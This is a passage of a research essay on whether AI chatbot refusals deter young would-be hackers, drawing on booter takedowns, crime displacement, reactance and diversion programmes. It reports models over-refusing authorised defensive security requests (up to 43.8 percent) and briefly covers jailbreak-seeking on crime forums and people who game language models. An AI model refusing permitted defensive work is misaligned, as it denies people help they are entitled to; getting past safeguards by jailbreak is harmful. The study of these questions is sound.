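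Doubt of this kind could matter for AI models too, though mostly outside the mainstream services. Someone who buys access to a "Dark AI" model from a stranger can't tell who reads the requests. If novices thought that police ran some of these services, those refused by an ordinary chatbot might have fewer alternatives they felt safe using. This is speculation, and fake services run by police would raise difficult legal questions about entrapment.

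### What a warning in a refusal would have to say

Prichard and colleagues argue that for people to heed a warning, it has to attract attention, be short and clear, name a specific harm, explain how to avoid it, and come from a source they believe. A general statement that the model can't help with illegal activities meets few of these conditions. A better reply to the young gamer might say that knocking a player offline is a crime even in a game, that police in Britain have visited people who used booters, and that the game's publisher can deal with a cheating opponent.

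On their page for the third campaign, the Dutch police gave a concrete warning that readers could lose their computer or phone and get a criminal record that makes it hard to find an internship. A 15-year-old may be more afraid of losing a phone next week than of a theoretical prison sentence.

It is uncertain whether a teenager would believe a chatbot's warning. A police advert carries official authority, while a chatbot is a commercial product that users know is sometimes wrong. Linking to an official page might help. In one experiment on suspicious web links, 38 percent of people followed a static warning, compared with 61 percent when a chatbot added security advice. People will therefore sometimes take a warning more seriously when they can discuss it, but the people in this experiment had no wish to commit a crime. Prichard and colleagues also report that trust falls when users think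 a chatbot is trying to deceive them.

If a model tells every would-be booter customer that the police will find them, the claim will be false for nearly all of them. Young people talk to each other, and each one who ignores the threat without consequence gives the others a reason to ignore the next. A provider can say that it keeps records and may close the account if both are true, but it should mention reports to the police only if it makes them. Saying that the act is illegal is safer because it stays true however few people the police catch. If Collier and colleagues are right about the British adverts, it may also work better on beginners.

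A statement about the law has to be correct where the user lives, and a model may not know where that is. The European police forces could write a separate advert for each country, in its language and about its law. A model could name the law when the user's location is clear and otherwise say that most countries treat such attacks as crimes.

People stop noticing warnings they see too often. Changing a warning's appearance can slow this down, and a language model can easily reword each warning and refer to what the user has just asked.

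None of the experiments described here put its warning inside an AI model's refusal. A provider could test this by randomly giving users who ask for hacking help either a bare refusal or one of several warnings, then counting how many in each group ask again. If 30 percent gave up after a bare refusal and 40 percent after a warning, a trial would need about 360 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which a large provider could probably find. Comparing a plain statement of the law with a threat, an appeal to fairness and an offer of help would also show whether fear adds to the deterrent effect.

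Such a trial would miss users who asked elsewhere. A provider could add warnings in some countries before others and compare the number of attacks, as Moneva and Leukfeldt did with adverts. But most people who use booters may never ask a chatbot first, so even a very persuasive warning might change the national total too little to measure.

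## Whether blocked users go elsewhere

Refusals could prevent a lot of harm if most people give up when a chatbot refuses them, but they prevent very little if everyone moves on to another tool after a few minutes' delay.

### Five ways to move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of an American guide for police, lists five forms of displacement. The guide isn't about AI, so the last column of the table is an inference.

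| Form | A burglar might | A refused user might |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Come back at another hour | Wait until someone posts a working jailbreak |
| Spatial | Try a street without the new locks | Ask a different chatbot |
| Target | Break into a shop instead of a house | Pick a victim whose password is easy to guess |
| Tactical | Break a window instead of forcing the door | Pay a booter or download a finished script |
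| Offence | Take up shoplifting | Cheat other players out of money instead of hacking them |

Displacement is *benign* when it reduces harm, for example when robbers turn to petty theft, and *malign* when it increases harm because the new crimes are more serious or affect more vulnerable people. If a teenager can't get a password-stealing program and plays a crude prank instead, the displacement is benign. If the teenager looks for the program in a criminal chat group and stays there, it is probably malign.

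A refusal could also lead to the opposite of displacement, known as diffusion of benefits. A user refused by one chatbot may assume that the others will refuse too, and never try them.

### Measuring how much crime moves

The standard measure is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*. It compares three areas. *R* is the number of crimes where the measure operates, *D* is the number in a nearby area that crime might move to, and *C* is the number in a similar control area that the measure shouldn't affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the quotient as:

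WDQ = (*D*₁/*C*₁ − *D*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*R*₁/*C*₁ − *R*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose a council fits better locks on one housing estate, with these invented results:

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after |
|---|---|---|
| Estate with new locks (*R*) | 200 | 100 |
| Neighbouring streets (*D*) | 100 | 130 |
| Similar estate across town (*C*) | 400 | 400 |

The top of the formula is 130/400 − 100/400 = 0.075, and the bottom is 100/400 − 200/400 = −0.25, so the quotient is −0.3. For every ten burglaries that the locks prevented, three more took place next door. Across the two areas, there were 70 fewer burglaries in total.

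A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved but the measure still reduced crime overall. Below −1, the displaced crime outweighs the reduction. A positive quotient means that crime fell in the neighbouring streets too.

The control area matters because crime may be changing everywhere. If burglaries across town had risen from 400 to 500, the quotient would be only about −0.03, since the general rise would explain nearly all of the increase nearby. Bowers and Johnson also require that crime first fall in the target area. Otherwise the prevention measure has displaced nothing, and any rise nearby has some other cause.

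To calculate the quotient for refusals, a researcher would need to count attacks by people who had moved to other tools. Burglary researchers can count the crimes in a ring around the estate. A chatbot has no equivalent surrounding area, and no company can see what its former users do on other services or on their own computers.

### Evidence from gas, motorcycles and burglary

The most striking evidence that people blocked from one method don't always turn to another comes from suicide, even though people tend to assume that anyone desperate enough will find another way. In the early 1960s, British kitchen gas contained carbon monoxide and was used in more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that suicides by gas had almost disappeared by 1975. Yearly suicides from all methods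 fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide rose in most other European countries.

That fall of about 2,000 deaths a year was nearly as large as the number of people who had used gas. Other changes in British life may have contributed, but the total would hardly have changed if everyone had switched to another method. Almost every home had gas, and using it took little preparation. Many people apparently got through a crisis because no equally easy method was available.

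In 1980, West Germany began to fine people who rode motorcycles without a helmet. The rule was meant for road safety, but it also made anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse stand out unless they had a helmet with them. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell by more than 60 percent and that thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise afterwards.

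Cars and bicycles may have been poor substitutes for motorcycles. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that a motorcycle is much better than a bicycle for getting home late at night if home is several miles away. A car is harder to steal because the thief has to break into it, and it may also require more knowledge and be less exciting to drive.

Both cases support refusals only if the alternatives to a chatbot are also poor, and some of them may work just as well.

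Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. The evaluators had checked for displacement or diffusion of benefits 572 times in all, since many looked for several forms. They found displacement in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent.

The 26 percent figure measures how often evaluators found any displacement, not how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could use only 13 of the studies to estimate the size of the effect. Where crime did move in those studies, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction that the measure had achieved.

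The review is also weak evidence on changes of method, the kind of displacement that matters most here. Nearly half of its checks looked for crime moving to another place. Only 49 looked for a change of method, and 11 of those found one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

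The same guide describes which offenders are likely to go elsewhere. Career criminals tend to look for other opportunities, while opportunistic offenders are more likely to stop. People who offend for money usually look for another source, but those who act on emotion are less likely to go elsewhere once the situation changes. Offenders of all kinds prefer places and methods they already know. The angry 15-year-old gamer should therefore be easier to stop than someone who steals accounts to sell them, unless the gamer already knows about booters.

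One of the guide's examples is underage drinking. If police close a shop that sells alcohol to teenagers, its young customers probably won't go to another, because most shops refuse to serve them and they may not know which ones will. Refusals should work best under similar conditions, when nearly every chatbot refuses and a beginner doesn't know where to find one that won't. If one company refuses while its competitors help, the user can easily switch.

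### What happened when police closed booters

Booters, whose customers are young and unskilled, are the closest online parallel. Those customers can switch to a rival site in a few clicks, and researchers can count the attacks. The estimates below for 2016 and 2018 come from Collier and colleagues, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
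|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

Losing a single booter usually made little difference. When one went offline for internal reasons, as in March 2018, its customers seemed to move to other booters, and the total number of attacks stayed level. Attacks fell for longer when many booters became hard to reach at once. By analogy, refusals by one AI company may mostly send users to other companies, while refusals across the industry could reduce the total number of attacks.

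The HackForums closure is the event most like a refusal, because it only added an obstacle. The forum removed the section where booters advertised and banned their adverts. The booters could keep running, but customers had more trouble finding and comparing them. Attacks on British targets were 48 percent lower than expected for 15 weeks.

Some users moved to a replacement forum, which appeared a few months later and had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. Booters also began to run their own channels on Discord and Telegram. The closure may not explain all of the effect, since Israeli police had arrested the two alleged operators of vDOS, a very large booter, seven weeks earlier.

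The seizures of December 2018 took seven working booters offline, including two of the three biggest. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Smaller booters also gained customers, though a sudden influx sometimes stopped them from working properly. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name. Vu and colleagues estimate that recovery took about six weeks rather than ten, so the length of the effect is uncertain.

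Collier and colleagues also suspected that booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which flood a victim directly. The decoy servers could record only attacks that bounced off other people's servers. From March 2019 the decoys recorded little growth, but the booters' own counters kept rising. Anyone relying on the decoys alone would have mistaken some of this displacement for a success.

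#### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied the operation that began in December 2022 by combining four sets of attack records with data on visits to the seized sites. Of the 48 booters that police seized, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and most had a web address almost identical to the old one. Traffic to the returning sites was still 80 to 90 percent lower than before.

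The second round in May 2023 achieved much less. Police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December, and all 11 returned. Perhaps the operators willing to quit had already done so. Those who remained were also better prepared, and the nine booters seized twice typically had a new address working about an hour after registering it.

The researchers hosted the warning page that visitors to seized booters landed on, so they could follow people from one seized site to another. Of roughly 653,000 internet addresses, a quarter turned up at two or more sites, and fewer than 1 percent at more than ten. At least a quarter of the visitors therefore seemed to know more than one booter. The rest may have given up or gone to a booter that was still running, where the researchers couldn't see them.

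Attacks soon recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters replaced the old ones, or that users found other services and methods. Another possibility is that casual customers left while a smaller number of heavy users moved elsewhere and carried on. The police may not have caused all of the initial fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

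When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had been paying through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Many teenagers could have learned to make that switch in an afternoon. This is rare evidence of individual customers' choices, but some of those who didn't switch may have moved to another booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable.

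These results may not carry over directly to AI models. The seizures came with arrests and warnings, so some users may have left out of fear, which an ordinary refusal is less likely to cause. But a seizure happens once and its effect fades as sites return, whereas a chatbot can keep refusing every day. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says that if booters became a niche service for committed criminals and stopped being a casual tool for teenagers, "that alone would be a win". The same modest goal would suit refusals.

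### Where a refused AI user can go

When a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, a young gamer's obvious alternative is a booter, which needs no programming. A gamer who switches to one may therefore be more likely to succeed than if the chatbot had supplied some code.

To learn what offenders think of the AI alternatives, Dupont and colleagues searched cybercrime forums for discussions of malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025. They kept 163 threads from 21 forums, with posts by 1,661 people. Much of the material came from forums for experienced criminals, and some of the posters were probably undercover analysts, so the threads are an imperfect guide to what beginners think.

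Some forum members who compared mainstream chatbots described DeepSeek and Grok as more permissive, and Claude as harder to manipulate. Dupont and colleagues didn't test these claims, and newer versions may behave quite differently. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of the 61 threads about legally available tools, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. This suggests that refusals had not driven most of these members away from the best-known service. Many stayed and looked for jailbreaks, although working ones were becoming scarce.

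Open-weight models appealed to members because they had fewer restrictions and members could run them on their own computers, where nobody else could read the requests. Several believed that OpenAI and Anthropic pass information to the police. A user who moves to a private model also escapes every other safeguard, including warnings and account bans.

The drawback of local models was their quality. One member told others "You'll never get even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial model. When another asked about training a model to write malware on a single gaming graphics card, others replied that it would take months or years of work and the result would never be perfect.

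These complaints are now partly out of date, because by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones. They were more capable than ChatGPT was in November 2025, when the Bandai Channel suspect allegedly used it. The largest models still need far more computing power than a teenager's gaming PC has, but companies rent out access to them. Some of these companies add their own safeguards, and a beginner may not know which ones don't.

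AI products sold to criminals are probably the worst of the AI alternatives for a novice. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but only six came up more than twice. Members often dismissed them as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added. When someone asked where to find one called DarkGPT, another replied that it "sounds suspicious and very marketing to attract newbies". Buyers also worried that a seller could take whatever they stole, or that the service might be a police trap.

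A user blocked by a chatbot could turn to a ready-made script instead. Hughes and colleagues found that novices on hacking forums already rely on these. Scripts are less flexible than a chatbot, but for common attacks they may be as useful to a beginner.

A user refused by an AI model can ask people on a forum instead. The answers may be slower and ruder, and elite forums don't admit beginners. But a beginner may also make friends on a forum.

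### How much harm refusals prevent if some users move

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI model refuses 100 people who want help with an attack, and each would have done the same amount of harm with that help. Fifty stop, 20 get past the refusal, and 30 move to a tool that is 40 percent as useful.

The 20 who get through do all the harm they would have done anyway. The 30 who move do 40 percent of theirs, as much as 12 people would have done. Together that is 32 percent of the original harm, so the refusals prevent 68 percent. If the other tool is 90 percent as useful, the 30 do as much harm as 27 people would have done, and the refusals prevent 53 percent.

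In general, if a share *g* get through, a share *m* move, and the alternative is *u* times as useful as the model:

share of harm prevented = 1 − *g* − *m* × *u*

Even if the 30 people who moved found a perfect substitute, refusals would still prevent half of the harm, because 50 people stopped. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 50 people stop. The table shows the results if fewer people stop, or if those who stop are the least dangerous.

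| Assumption | Prevented if the alternative is 40% as useful | Prevented if it is 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 stop, 20 get through, 30 move | 68% | 53% |
| 10 stop, 20 get through, 70 move | 52% | 17% |
| 50 stop, 20 get through, 30 move, but those who don't stop would each do twice as much harm | 57% | 37% |

Better open-weight models therefore reduce the preventive effect of refusals most when few people give up after being refused. If most people give up, refusals can remain worthwhile even after those models catch up. The PayPal figures and the fall in traffic to returning booters are some evidence that many casual users stop using a service when it becomes harder to use.

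The example also assumes that all 100 people would have attacked if the model had helped. Suppose 20 of the 50 who stopped were only curious and would not have attacked. That leaves 80 real attackers, and with the weaker alternative, refusals prevented the harm of 48 of them, or 60 percent.

A provider's own records would show none of this. They would show only that harm through its model had fallen from 100 to 20, an apparent reduction of 80 percent. With the weaker alternative, the equivalent of 12 attacks would take place elsewhere. If nothing else changed, Bowers and Johnson's quotient would be −12/80, or −0.15. With the better alternative, the equivalent of 27 attacks would take place elsewhere, and the quotient would be −27/80, or about −0.34.

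### When the alternative is a forum

In the cases described so far, a user who moves elsewhere can do at most the harm they first intended. A user who moves to a forum may meet people who suggest other crimes, and could then do more harm than they first intended, which is called malign displacement.

Suppose 10 of the 30 people who move go to a forum, make friends there, and each commit two further offences they would not otherwise have committed. If each offence is as harmful as the original attack, this adds the equivalent of 20 attacks. The harm prevented falls from 68 to 48 percent with the weaker alternative, and from 53 to 33 percent with the better one.

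On these assumptions, the refusals would do more harm than good only if each of the 10 committed about seven further offences on average, or more than five with the better alternative. That sounds like a lot for a typical teenager, but harm from hacking is very uneven. One who joined a group like Scattered Spider could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of many successful refusals.

There is no direct evidence that refusals send people to forums, or that those who go become worse offenders as a result. Hacking is linked to having deviant friends, but that link doesn't show which comes first. Some people would have joined a forum whatever the chatbot told them, so only those who joined because of a refusal count against refusals.

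Forums also differ. After the seizures of December 2022, many HackForums posts about denial-of-service attacks told people not to mention the attacks or said they were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the National Crime Agency also posts there and replies to people who ask for criminal tools. A teenager who goes there after an AI model refuses to help may therefore get a reply from the agency.

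## How refusals can provoke or alienate users

A refusal that insults or frustrates someone who was only half interested in an attack could give that person a stronger reason to go ahead, which is a worse result than sending them to another tool.

### Settings that supply a motive

Criticism from the psychologist Richard Wortley led Cornish and Clarke to add provocation to their scheme. In his studies of prisons and pubs, Wortley noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in both. He calls such influences precipitators and distinguishes four kinds. The last column of the table contains inferences about how these apply to AI models.

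| Precipitator | Effect on people | How a refusal might have this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Bring an offence to mind | A curious user learns that the question leads to something forbidden |
| Pressures | Push people to conform or obey | Friends are watching, so giving up means losing face |
| Permissions | Make an offence easier to excuse | The user decides that the company treats everyone as a criminal anyway |
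| Provocations | Frustrate or insult people | A harmless question gets a lecture |

Wortley warned that clumsy controls can become precipitators. Searches and petty rules in a prison may humiliate inmates enough to start the trouble they were meant to prevent, and officers who respond by tightening the rules may make it worse. Very lax control can also cause trouble, because inmates may take it as permission. He therefore recommends dealing with precipitators first and then restricting opportunities.

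Cornish and Clarke argue that provocation matters mainly in places people can't easily leave. If they are right, the main effect of a rude refusal should be that the company loses a customer, since anyone can leave a chatbot by closing a window. The 15-year-old gamer may be an exception, because the teenager was already angry about losing the match.

### Reactance and defiance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or feel someone threatening it, want to get it back. Psychologists call this motivation reactance. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), its strength depends on how much the freedom matters and how serious the threat seems. A teenager who badly wants to know how booting works should therefore react more strongly to a refusal than one who asked out of boredom.

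Chatbots can cause mild reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) asked 158 American adults to imagine that a chatbot corrected them as they were about to make an unwise choice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. On a scale from 1 to 7, anger averaged 2.45 after a blunt correction and 1.73 after a polite one, and perceived threat to freedom averaged 2.75 and 2.00 respectively. These differences are fairly large by the usual standards of psychology, but even people who got the blunt correction mostly disagreed that it had made them angry. They also remained free to ignore the advice, whereas a user can't ignore a refusal.

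A polite refusal may also make users less angry without making them less likely to ask again. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research on people turning down a friend's request. Softening the refusal with words such as "may" or "could" made it seem more polite, but it didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

Bada and colleagues list several ways crime prevention might backfire. A ban can make an activity more attractive, which they call the "forbidden fruit effect". Official attention can also become a badge of honour that raises an offender's standing with friends. These ideas come from research on offline crime, and the review presents them as theories about why some programmes increase offending. If they also apply to AI, a teenager might show off a screenshot of an account ban.

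The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed defiance theory in 1993 to explain why the same punishment deters some people and leads others to offend more. He argued that punishment increases crime when offenders think it unfair, have weak ties to whoever imposes it, take it as a rejection of themselves and refuse to feel ashamed. He expected offenders who think it fair and have strong ties to the punisher to offend less.

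A refusal is barely a punishment, though an account ban comes closer. Few users have any tie to an AI company, so they nearly always meet one of Sherman's conditions for defiance. Whether they think a refusal is unfair depends on its wording and on what they were trying to do. A student who asks an innocent question and is treated as a criminal has the best reason to feel insulted, but that student had no plan to attack anyone, so defiance would have to lead them into a crime they weren't already considering.

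David Matza, whose work inspired the theory of digital drift, thought that young people find it easier to break the law when they see its enforcement as unjust. In *Digital drift and the "sense of injustice"*, Holt, Brewer and Goldsmith (2019) argue that the way police and industry respond to hacking can make young hackers feel this injustice, so heavy-handed enforcement may push drifting teenagers further into crime. Their argument is theoretical, and it concerns a system that can arrest and prosecute people, which gives teenagers much more to resent than a chatbot does.

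Matza thought inconsistency was one source of delinquents' sense of injustice. A model that refuses a question on Monday and answers it on Tuesday could look arbitrary in the same way.

### Getting past the model as a game

Some users are more interested in getting past a refusal than in the answer it withholds. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who try to make language models misbehave, found that they did so out of curiosity, for fun and out of concern about the models' risks. Some made it a game with a known goal, and one had challenged friends and family to play. The interviewees were not criminals, and many wanted to expose weaknesses so that companies would fix them.

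Many young people also take up hacking out of curiosity and for the challenge, so some of them may well see a refusal as a puzzle, though this is an inference. In the earlier five-step example, novices had a fixed 30 percent chance of quitting after each refusal, but someone who enjoys the challenge might become less likely to quit as it gets harder.

A refusal that provokes users to try to outwit the model need not lead to more crime. A teenager who wanted to beat the model may lose interest after succeeding and never run the code, and arguing with a chatbot may take up time otherwise spent attacking someone. But a teenager who succeeds also has a working tool and can tell friends about it. Nobody seems to have followed such users to learn which outcome is more common.

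### How people react to different refusals

Experiments on the wording of refusals have studied ordinary users, mostly adults recruited online, rather than offenders. Applying the results to young hackers is therefore an inference.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies with about 105 people in total. One study covered requests the model was unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests its rules forbade. People found a brief refusal with no reason the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked replies that steered them to something else.

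Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment in which 480 American adults rated 3,840 replies. Each question was neutral, but the researchers gave participants a good or bad reason for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes that could offend a particular group. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer, and included "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details or an explicit refusal. Partial compliance reduced how helpful and satisfying people found the reply by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

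In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, participants liked full answers best even when they were playing someone with a bad motive, so user preference is a poor measure of whether a reply is safe. Those playing malicious users also reacted worse to refusals than those playing innocent ones. This role-play is the closest the experiments come to testing offenders, but it is a weak substitute. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role, and pretending to want an offensive joke is very different from wanting revenge on a rival.

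Users dislike moral refusals more than technical ones. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, refusals for lack of ability or information 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds 8 percent. Users penalised ethical refusals less when the request was plainly about something illegal. If this holds for hacking, a refusal to attack a named person should cause less resentment than a refusal to explain how such attacks work.

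Current models mostly give ethical reasons for refusing, the kind that users dislike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70 percent gave an ethical reason and 23 percent gave none. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, described refusals that open with an apology followed by moral judgment. The apology has since largely disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4 percent or fewer.

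Li and colleagues worry that such judgments shame or provoke users, even when they look like concern. For example, suggesting a mental health professional in response to a violent request may imply that the user is ill. But the researchers didn't test how users react. Their 70 percent figure also includes plain statements that something is a crime, because they count illegality as an ethical reason. The research on search adverts suggests that such statements may help beginners. A provider could still warn users that something is illegal without moralizing.

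#### Annoyance and behaviour

People who dislike a refusal don't necessarily act on it, and only one of these studies, Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, measured what they did next. An experiment would have required randomly choosing which risky requests to answer, so the study instead used the fact that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests. It compared conversations of both kinds in public chat logs and checked whether the user sent another message.

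Thirteen samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate of how a refusal affects whether users continue. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, refused users were an estimated 8 points more likely to continue, but the margin of error ran from 6 points less likely to 22 points more likely. Kireyev traced this estimate to persistent users who retried the request.

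A company would count the users who leave after a refusal as a loss, but for crime prevention they might be a success if they also gave up the idea. The logs can't show whether they did, and they cover risky requests in general. They do show that users left more often than they persisted, at least within a single conversation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a model repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation reaches a dead end and the user either escalates or stops.

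Explaining refusals raises users' satisfaction mainly when refusals are rare. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the chatbot refused two of 18 questions. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. A teenager learning about security often asks questions that sound suspicious, so they may be refused too often for explanations to help.

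### Refusing people who defend computers

People who ask about attacks in order to stop them have the strongest grounds for complaint. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from someone with permission to do the work. Three models released in 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

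| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system more secure | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of requests without them. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. When the researchers removed such statements, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers make them too. For a student who has honestly explained what they are doing, a refusal is close to the kind of unfairness that Sherman described.

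These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals automatically and included vague answers in the count. In a check of 200 replies, the automatic method labelled 50 percent as refusals, while human readers labelled 35 percent. The models are also two years old, so current ones may do better or worse.

Refusing more often doesn't reliably stop attackers either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can refuse defenders and still answer malicious requests whose purpose is disguised.

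### Is irritation a small price?

A strong reply is that an annoyed student can look elsewhere for an answer, while the victim of a serious attack can't undo it. None of the studies above found anyone who committed an offence because a model refused them, and Chatbot Arena users minded refusals less when the request was clearly illegal.

This reply is weaker when a model refuses many innocent people to stop a few attackers. In the earlier example, refusing 10,000 questions about network flooding stopped three would-be attackers and turned away 9,990 innocent people. If the refusals provoked just one in 1,000 of those people into attacking, they would cause about ten attacks. Assuming all attacks are equally damaging, the harm would equal the benefit at a rate of about one in 3,300. The true rate could well be zero, but a rate of one in 3,300 would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment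 with a few hundred volunteers.

If the model refused only 20 of the questions, 10 from attackers and 10 from innocent people, the refusals would lose their benefit only if they provoked three of the 10 innocent people, which is hard to believe. Provocation is therefore mainly an argument against broad refusals, and a weak one against refusing someone who asks for help to knock a particular player offline.

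Providers could settle much of this with their own records. Following Kireyev's method, they could find users who asked nearly the same innocent security question, some of whom the model happened to refuse, and count how many in each group later made clearly malicious requests. A higher count among the refused users would support the theory that refusals provoke people. Equal counts would suggest that refusals only irritate them, though some refused users might have gone to another service and behaved worse there.

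A provider running the trial of different warnings described earlier could add a group that gets a moral lecture. If those users tried again more often than users who got a neutral refusal, the lecture would be doing harm that the provider could easily avoid. To learn what providers can't see, police could ask the teenagers referred to them whether a chatbot ever refused to help them and what they did next.

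## What diversion programmes do for young hackers

A refusal only withholds help, while diversion programmes also offer young hackers something, such as a meeting with an officer who explains the law or a lawful place to practise. If one of these reduces offending, a chatbot might be able to provide it too. But researchers have barely tested diversion programmes for hackers, and the strongest evidence on diversion comes from other kinds of youth crime.

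### Cyber Choices

Britain's main programme is Cyber Choices, which the National Crime Agency coordinates and police cybercrime teams deliver. The agency's *Cyber Choices* web page explains the Computer Misuse Act with everyday examples. In one, a girl uses a booter on a friend who is beating her at an online game, much as the 15-year-old gamer wants to do.

Derbyshire County Council's *Derby and Derbyshire Cyber Choices Toolkit* (2023) describes how a young person enters the programme. Anyone worried about a young person, including parents, teachers and social workers, can make a referral. The regional police unit checks whether police already know the person, assesses the risk and assigns an officer. For anyone under 18, the officer gets a parent's written consent and arranges a meeting, often at school and with another adult present.

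At the meeting, the officer asks about the young person's skills, forums, usernames and motives, and they agree on a plan, which may include lessons on the law and how hacking harms victims, security puzzles, a coding club or careers advice. The officer reviews progress regularly and stays available for advice after the case closes.

One of the toolkit's cases involves an autistic seven-year-old who played Roblox, an online gaming platform. He gave an online friend his password, and the friend stole his money. The boy then learned from YouTube how people guess passwords, got into other friends' accounts and took money from them. His school referred him, and an officer taught his mother how to keep him safer online, met him at school and gave him some simple activities.

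Police also contact people they suspect of an offence, such as the customers of a booter they have shut down. Bada and colleagues describe three ways of doing this:

- A *cease and desist letter* tells the person to stop a particular activity and warns of prosecution.
- In a *police visit*, an officer discusses the suspected activity and the law, mentions that police can seize equipment, and suggests lawful uses for the person's skills.
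- A *workshop* is a voluntary day of talks on the law, training and jobs, which police run with security companies. Young participants bring a parent or guardian.

### The Dutch programmes

The Dutch police and prosecutors developed Hack_Right for young people who have committed a first hacking offence. It places them with organisations, often security companies, where they learn about ethical hacking (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), complete technical assignments and reflect on their offence. In 2018 it placed 11 hackers aged 12 to 23, while Dutch police were arresting about 70 young people a year for cybercrime, according to NL Times' *Dutch police send young hackers to intern at IT companies* (2018).

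Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* presents Hack_Right as an alternative to prison, but prosecutors can also add it to an ordinary punishment, in which case it isn't strictly diversion.

Researchers interviewed 28 developers, referrers, staff and participants about the first 14 placements. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* reports that the content varied between participants, and that participants were more critical than the people running the placements. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (2023) concludes that the programme needs a firmer theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. These studies examined design and delivery, so they don't show whether participants reoffended less.

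The Dutch police have since developed a one-day event for people aged 12 to 25 who are interested in computing and inclined to test legal limits online. *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* (Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede, 2024) evaluates three editions. It omits the event's name because the organisers present it to young people as a day for IT talent and deliberately don't mention risk.

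The organisers recruited mainly through school lessons and social media, and used an online test to choose whom to invite. Young people completed 736 tests, the organisers invited 403 people, and 97 came. Andriessen and colleagues suspect that police involvement put off some of those invited. The organisers also invited many people who scored low on risk but high on skill, so the event only partly reached the people it was meant for.

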